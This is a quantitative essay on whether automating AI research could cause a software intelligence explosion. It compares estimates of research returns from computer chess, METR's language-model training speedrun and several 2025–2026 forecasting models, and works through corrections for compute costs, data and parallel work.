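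Ho's February article gives a reason to lower the estimate again. Some inventions save more computing in larger training runs, so part of what looks like research progress may come from using a few old inventions at larger scale. He concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, although the faster rate of progress is evidence that it is more likely.

### How the explosion models choose r

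Forethought's March 2025 report starts from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and adds a rough one for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent, which gives an r of 4. The report then adjusts upward for techniques such as fine-tuning that multiply the gains from better training, and again for software progress that makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper. Each adjustment could be as large as a factor of two. This gives a best guess for r of about 1 to 4 for current research, which Forethought lowers to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is held constant.

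Davidson and Houlden followed a similar procedure in August 2025 but gave a number for every step.

| Reason for the step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | start | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| No growth in chips for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to find ideas for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
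| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments multiply r by about 2.9 and the downward ones cut it to less than a third, so r ends close to where it started. The adjustments are mostly judgements. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose 2. The final value of r would be 1.0 with a factor of 1.7 and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

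The starting estimate matters just as much. The same steps applied to the Stockfish estimate give an r of about 0.7. But the factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition and may not apply to chess. Without that factor, the Stockfish estimate gives an r of about 1.3, which is on the other side of the threshold.

Davidson and Houlden draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, rather than using 1.2 alone. They treat equal proportional steps within the range as equally likely. This puts about 58 per cent of the probability above 1, which gives their estimate of a roughly 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate. If they had centred a range of the same proportional width on 0.7, the chance would have been about 34 per cent.

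Models from 2026 rest on little new evidence about r. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, very close to the medians of 1.41 and 0.985 that Erdil and colleagues found for computer vision. The 90 per cent interval for the computer vision λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, and a value near the bottom, like Stockfish's 0.39, would make any acceleration much more gradual.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues against using a fixed λ. The article calls it implausible that doubling the number of researchers would keep helping as much at the enormous numbers automation would bring, because research can only be split into so many useful tasks at once. Stockfish's λ comes from a period when testing grew by 23 per cent a year, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a sudden thousandfold increase.

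*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different condition for an explosion. In its model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Under this condition, software research could contribute to an explosion even if its own r were too low to sustain one.

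### The equation at four values of r

Putting different values of r into the feedback equation shows how much the uncertainty about it matters. The table uses 0.5 (near the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range), 0.83 (the Stockfish estimate), 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden's central value) and 3 (near the top of their range). It assumes that AI systems do all the research, that the first doubling of efficiency takes one month and that there is no ceiling. A p of 1 means that research consists only of thinking and nobody duplicates anyone else's work. Extra researchers help much less when p is 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's central value.

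| r | Efficiency after 6 months, p = 1 | After 12 months, p = 1 | After 6 months, p = 0.3 | After 12 months, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7-fold | 13-fold | 18-fold | 84-fold |
| 0.83 | 24-fold | 160-fold | 44-fold | 930-fold |
| 1.2 | 590-fold | infinite in month 10 | 97-fold | 37,000-fold |
| 3 | infinite in month 3 | – | 1,800-fold | infinite in month 8 |

With p at 1, whether r is above or below the threshold matters within a year. Efficiency rises 160-fold in that time at r = 0.83, while at r = 1.2 the equation breaks down after about nine months because efficiency becomes infinite.

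If p is 0.3, an observer would have trouble telling an r of 0.83 from an r of 1.2 for quite a while. After six months, efficiency has risen 44-fold with the lower r and 97-fold with the higher, a difference of just over one doubling. The lower p is, the less extra researchers matter, so r has less effect on the pace of progress.

The starting pace can matter more than r. If the first doubling takes two months instead of one, everything takes twice as long, so the six-month figures apply at twelve months instead. At p = 0.3, a field with an r of 1.2 and the slower start would improve 97-fold in a year, while one with Stockfish's r and the faster start would improve 930-fold. The field with the higher r would eventually overtake the other unless it reached its limits first.

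Davidson and Houlden's assumptions can be used to convert these paths into years of AI progress. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, that full automation makes this eight times as fast, and that software accounts for half of all AI progress. One year of ordinary AI progress then equals eight doublings of software. With p at 0.3 and no ceiling, the first year after automation would bring 1.3 years of progress if r is 0.5, 2.6 years if it is 0.83 and 4 years if it is exactly 1. If r is 1.2, the equation diverges in the eleventh month, though the ceiling in their full model prevents this.

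Their main estimate is a roughly 60 per cent chance that at least three years of progress will fit into one, and a roughly 20 per cent chance that at least ten will. With Stockfish's r, progress slows down but still falls only slightly short of three years in one. Compressing ten years into one is much harder without acceleration, since at r = 1 it would take an initial speed-up of 20-fold instead of eightfold.

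### What the speedrun could add to Stockfish

Stockfish's main advantage is that it has a record of effort, and the speedrun has nothing comparable. Fishtest counts the tests run each day, including tests of changes that failed. Erdil and colleagues matched these counts with 255 measurements of the engine's efficiency over about a decade. The amount of testing also varied enough for them to estimate λ separately.

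A test is still not the same as an hour of work, because developers who get access to more computers can run more tests without having more ideas. The counts also leave out research on other game-playing programs that Stockfish could borrow from. The speedrun has the same problem with borrowed ideas, but METR has classified where each of the first 77 ideas came from, so an analyst can see how the results change when the borrowed ones are left out.

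The speedrun measures progress better than the chess estimate because it times the training of a language model directly, while the chess estimate depends on a formula that converts points into computing power. Experimenters can also start AI agents from any past speedrun record and give them a fixed budget.

So far the two series don't conflict. If β in the speedrun were the same as in Stockfish, a 1 per cent gain would have taken 39 per cent more work after the record time halved from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR found almost no increase, but it could easily have missed a rise of that size when it estimated the hours.

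Both series also contain jumps. Stockfish's came in 2020, with years of data on either side, so we can see how the engine improved afterwards. The speedrun's two large jumps are its latest records. Until contributors have worked on the new programs for a while, nobody can tell whether the jumps started a period of easier gains or were isolated events. A fit that includes them will depend heavily on how the statistical model treats sudden large gains.

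Even a perfect estimate from the speedrun would narrow the uncertainty about AI research only a little. The central estimates for the five fields that Erdil and colleagues studied run from 0.83 to 3.5 and typically differ from their average by a factor of about 1.7. Suppose that AI research is one more field from the same population and that each series gives the exact r for its field. A forecast for AI research based on Stockfish alone would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.2, and adding the speedrun would reduce that to 2.0. Some of the spread between fields is measurement error, so both factors are probably too high, but the improvement would still be small. The speedrun should get more weight than this only if its returns are more like those of AI research than chess programming's are.

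## Why a speedrun's returns differ from the returns the models need

In some ways the speedrun is much closer to AI research than computer chess is. Contestants train a language model on hardware that never changes, as in models of a software intelligence explosion. But the language model is very small, the target is low, neither the target nor the training text changes, and an experiment costs less than a dollar. These differences would remain even if METR had counted every hour of human work and the record were far from the fastest possible time. Some make the speedrun's r too high as a guide to AI research, and others make it too low.

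### Cheaper training and more AI workers

A software explosion depends on how many AI researchers the same chips can run and how good each one is. A speedrun record measures only how long it takes to train one model, and that model is far too weak to do research.

Faster training doesn't automatically make a model cheaper to run. The 15-fold speedup between May 2024 and January 2025 left the time per token almost unchanged, so the January model probably cost about as much to run as the May one. The speedup would therefore have let a data centre run hardly any more copies of the model.

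Developers can use more efficient training to get the same result from a smaller model, which takes less computation to run. A common rule for large training runs is to scale the model and the amount of text in equal proportion. If a new method cuts the computation needed for a given result to a quarter, developers following this rule would train a model half the size on half the text, and it would take half as much computation to run. Each doubling of running efficiency then takes two doublings of training efficiency, so r for the number of AI workers is half of r for training. Forethought is more optimistic and expects running efficiency to improve at about the same rate as training efficiency, in which case r needs no correction.

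A developer could also use the savings to train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden double their starting estimate of r to account for this, treating a better researcher as equivalent to some larger number of ordinary ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to that exchange. In the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. The paper instead splits research into tasks, only some of which AI systems can do, and assumes that slow progress on some tasks holds back the whole. An explosion then needs two kinds of returns to be above 1:

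- Efficiency returns are the number of times the work done per chip doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- Capability returns are based on the most research a lab could do with unlimited chips, when only the tasks left to humans hold it back. They count how often this maximum doubles when research effort doubles.

The paper estimates capability returns from METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems complete in half of attempts. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. It calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's test set that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work left to humans. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

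Efficiency returns are only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress depends on the lower of capability returns and efficiency returns, so high capability returns can't make up for low efficiency returns. That removes much of the case for doubling r, although the paper still counts AI getting better at a task it can already do as an efficiency gain. In the paper's simulations, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent.

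The speedrun provides no evidence about capability returns because its target never gets harder. As a measure of efficiency, its r could be up to twice the correct value if the compute needed to run models falls only half as fast as the compute needed to train them. It could also be half the correct value if Davidson and Houlden are right about better models.

### Fixed text and no post-training

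The contest also leaves out most of what counts as software in models of an intelligence explosion. Contestants can't improve the training text, and each run ends when pretraining reaches the target. Forethought's definition of software includes better data, fine-tuning, prompting and the programs that let a model use tools.

Gains from these sources can be large. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. It also describes DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the computation.

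Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, estimated in 2026 how fast the arithmetic needed for this task has shrunk, but his estimate leaves all of this out. He had AI tools work out the number of tokens and operations behind each record, and compared the results with the original GPT-2. With model size and data held fixed, he estimates that the arithmetic fell 1.61-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 30-fold in all.

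Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold to the speedrun's own gains up to that point, and the rest came from using fewer operations. Karpathy's starting program already used the chips well, which left little room for improvement there. Because most of the gains came from fewer operations, the records are more relevant to long-run returns. A program can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip, but the number of operations can keep falling for much longer. The analysis doesn't cover the autumn 2026 records, and the October run got part of its speed by using processors that had been idle.

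The yearly rate has some outside support. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues rebuilt older training methods and measured how much computation each change saved. From those experiments, they derive a rate of 1.58-fold a year between 2012 and 2023 for models trained with about as much computation as the speedrun's. But the match with the speedrun rate is partly luck, because over the four years that both estimates cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun rate gives 6.77-fold.

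Including data raises Gundlach's rate to about 2.2-fold a year. Karpathy matched the small GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens, while OpenAI probably used about 100 billion. Gundlach suspects that much of this tenfold saving came from using the text better, for example by not repeating it many times, and that higher-quality text accounts for only a factor of two to four.

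Using the same research input for each output shows how much the choice of output matters. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that research staff at frontier companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The table uses this figure to calculate r as the simple ratio of growth rates.

| What counts as progress | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training, with model size and text fixed (Gundlach) | 1.6-fold | 0.5 |
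| Training, with better data included (Gundlach) | 2.2-fold | 0.9 |
| Running a model at a fixed test score (*Efficiency vs Capability*) | 3.2-fold | 1.3 |
| All training, including post-training (Epoch AI) | 10-fold | 2.6 |

The values of r mean little by themselves, because they combine staff figures that start in late 2022 with Gundlach's rates, which start in 2019. The ratios between them are more useful. Including data multiplies r by about 1.7, and including everything that makes training more efficient multiplies it by about 4.8. *Efficiency vs Capability* finds the same sensitivity in its simulations, where knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

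A broader definition of software raises r because gains from different sources multiply. Suppose pretraining methods and data work each have an r of 0.6, and researchers always split their time between the two in the same proportions. When total effort doubles, the effort on each doubles too. Each then contributes 0.6 doublings of efficiency, so the combined r is 1.2.

However, the gains may overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements that, judging by their separate effects, should have made training 21.7 times as efficient. Together they made it only 7.9 times as efficient, about two thirds as many doublings. If work on data and work on methods overlapped that much, r in the example would be 0.8 instead of 1.2.

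The speedrun's small model can bias the result in either direction. Some methods become more valuable as models grow, and a contest with a small model misses most of their benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 8 times less computation than an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text accounted for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain, counted in doublings. Other methods lose value as models grow, and the speedrun counts their small-model gains in full. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten carefully tuned optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The fastest kind, which includes Muon,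 sped up training 1.4-fold over the standard optimizer at 100 million parameters but only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. The speedrun's methods as a whole seem to lose less of their value, since Gundlach found only slightly smaller gains at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million. Frontier models are far larger, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain.

### The cost of an experiment

When the record stood at 90 seconds, a full run on eight rented H100s cost about 70 cents. According to METR, contestants commonly did most of their experiments on a single GPU or in a free online notebook, and used the full machine only for the final tests. A frontier company, by contrast, may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows how well a new pretraining method works on the largest models. Small trials are only a partial substitute. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's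 GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

The growth equation needs a second input to include this cost. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard equation in economics for output that depends on two inputs:

F = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

F is research input, K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, by people or AI systems. The exponent ε (epsilon) lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of computing power. A 1 per cent rise in K raises F by ε per cent. Putting F in place of effort in the growth equation gives

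(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · K^(ελ) · L^((1−ε)λ)

During a software explosion K stays the same, while the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, so L = cA. Collecting the constants into one number, k, leaves

(dA/dt)/A = k · A^((1−ε)λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if (1 − ε)λ is larger than β. The returns that have to be above 1 are therefore

(1 − ε) · λ/β

If ε is 2/3, r falls to a third of λ/β. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research input by only 26 per cent, and an explosion requires λ/β to be above 3.

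In the Cobb-Douglas form, a lab gets the most research for its money when it spends a share ε on computing and the rest on researchers, so its spending can be used to estimate ε. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share at frontier companies between 0.59 and 0.75, which lowers r to between 25 and 41 per cent of λ/β. In the speedrun, GPU time cost about a tenth as much as labour, which makes ε about 0.09. If AI agents replaced the contestants and shared a fixed set of GPUs, r would fall by only 9 per cent. An analyst who applies the speedrun's r to a frontier company without correction could overestimate the company's r almost threefold.

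Better software could reduce the correction by making experiments cheaper, which is one of the workarounds Forethought proposes. In the speedrun this happens automatically. A machine that needed 45 minutes for one run in May 2024 could do thirty in the same time once the record was 90 seconds. To include this effect, suppose the number of useful experiments per chip rises as A^φ. The factor 1 − ε then becomes

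1 − ε(1 − φ)

If φ (phi) is 1, experiments get cheaper as fast as software improves and the correction disappears. If φ is 0.5 and ε is 2/3, r falls to two thirds of λ/β. For the speedrun, φ is close to 1, because the target stays the same and every gain in speed makes the next experiment cheaper. Frontier companies keep raising their target, and if they put every saving into training better models, a frontier experiment costs as much as before and φ is near 0.

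The Cobb-Douglas form also assumes that thinking can replace computing to a moderate degree, and the evidence on this is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* applies two versions of its model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and gets opposite results. In the first version, labs can replace computing power with researchers fairly easily, so r would need little correction in the long run. The second accounts for the rising cost of experiments at the frontier and supports the restrictive case in which a fixed stock of chips stops the acceleration.

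### From dozens of people to millions of AI systems

By April 2026, 38 people had set speedrun records. An intelligence explosion could involve a million AI researchers or more, and a million is about 26,000 times as many. If λ is 1, progress becomes 26,000 times as fast. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, it becomes about 53 times as fast, and with 0.14, the rough lower limit from Prime Intellect's August runs, only about four times as fast. The speedrun's records can't show which λ is right, or whether any single λ would apply over such a range.

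Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a robot factory to explain why only so many researchers can do useful work at once. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise the limit, but creating those tools is itself a research problem.

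To add such a limit to the equation, suppose the number of researchers who can work usefully at once rises as A^ψ, while the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If ψ (psi) is 1 or more, the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, and the usual result holds. If ψ is below 1, there are eventually more researchers than useful work for them, and r becomes ψ · λ/β. With a λ/β of 2, for example, progress still accelerates when ψ is 0.75, though more slowly. When ψ is 0.5, growth settles at a constant exponential rate. Trammell describes the same three outcomes in words and notes that researchers have barely studied the parameter that determines which one occurs.

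Adding researchers can speed up progress only so much, partly because some work has to happen in order. This hardly limits the speedrun. Even if each of the 93 record programs took 45 minutes, running them all one after another would take less than three days. A new generation of frontier AI can take months to train, and adding researchers can't eliminate that wait.

The other reason is that a million AI researchers have to coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work, which is hard if they all think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The August agents had a mild version of this problem, since all the models found similar improvements. But copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without a training period. Trammell therefore expects that replacing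 people with AI could raise the limit a great deal, but only once.

He proposes using the speedrun to measure the limit. An experimenter would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same starting program and amount of time, and look for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work. Keeping both fixed helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

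Another clue is whether the improvements in the existing records depended on earlier ones. Contributors could have found independent improvements all at once, but they had to find dependent ones in sequence. Record 5 didn't depend on Muon, for example, but the changes to the attention window depended on FlexAttention.

### Whether the errors cancel

The table shows how each mismatch affects r. The last column gives the factor by which to multiply the speedrun's r to apply it to AI research.

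| Mismatch | The speedrun's r is | Multiply r by |
|---|---|---|
| Training time for one weak model instead of the supply of capable AI workers | too high or too low | 0.5 to 2 |
| Fixed text and no post-training | too low | 1.7 to 4.8 |
| Small model | too high or too low | unknown |
| Cheap experiments | too high | 0.25 to 1 (a third if ε is 2/3 and φ is 0) |
| Few people working at once | too high | ψ, or 1 if ψ is above 1 |

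Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16 for new scales of hardware doesn't apply to the speedrun, because contestants have used the same eight H100s from the start.

The errors could cancel. Suppose ε is 2/3 and experiments don't get cheaper, so that the compute correction cuts r to a third. If correcting for the contest's scope is the only thing that raises r, it has to triple it, which requires software as a whole to improve about 4.2-fold a year (1.61 cubed). Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, so 4.2-fold is quite possible. But an exact match would be a coincidence, because how fast developers improve data and post-training has no fixed connection to the share of their budget they spend on experiments.

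The corrections are also unlikely to cancel out, given the ranges in the table. Multiplying a speedrun r of 1 by the lowest values for output, scope and experiments gives about 0.2, and multiplying it by the highest gives nearly 10. If the three corrections are independent and each is uniformly distributed on a log scale across its range, the corrected r is within 20 per cent of the original only about one time in five.

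The middle of the combined range is about a 1.4-fold increase, but this is probably too high. The tenfold yearly rate behind the factor of 4.8 includes gains that appeared only because companies trained larger models, and those gains would be smaller with a fixed stock of chips. A limit on parallel work would lower r further, and a ψ of 0.7 would remove the whole increase.

It is unclear how large the downward corrections should be. METR (2026) considered bottlenecks in data, training, running AI systems and experiments, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. With a speedrun r of 1.3, a combined correction factor of 0.7 would move AI research below the threshold, and with an r of 0.8, a factor of 1.3 would move it above.
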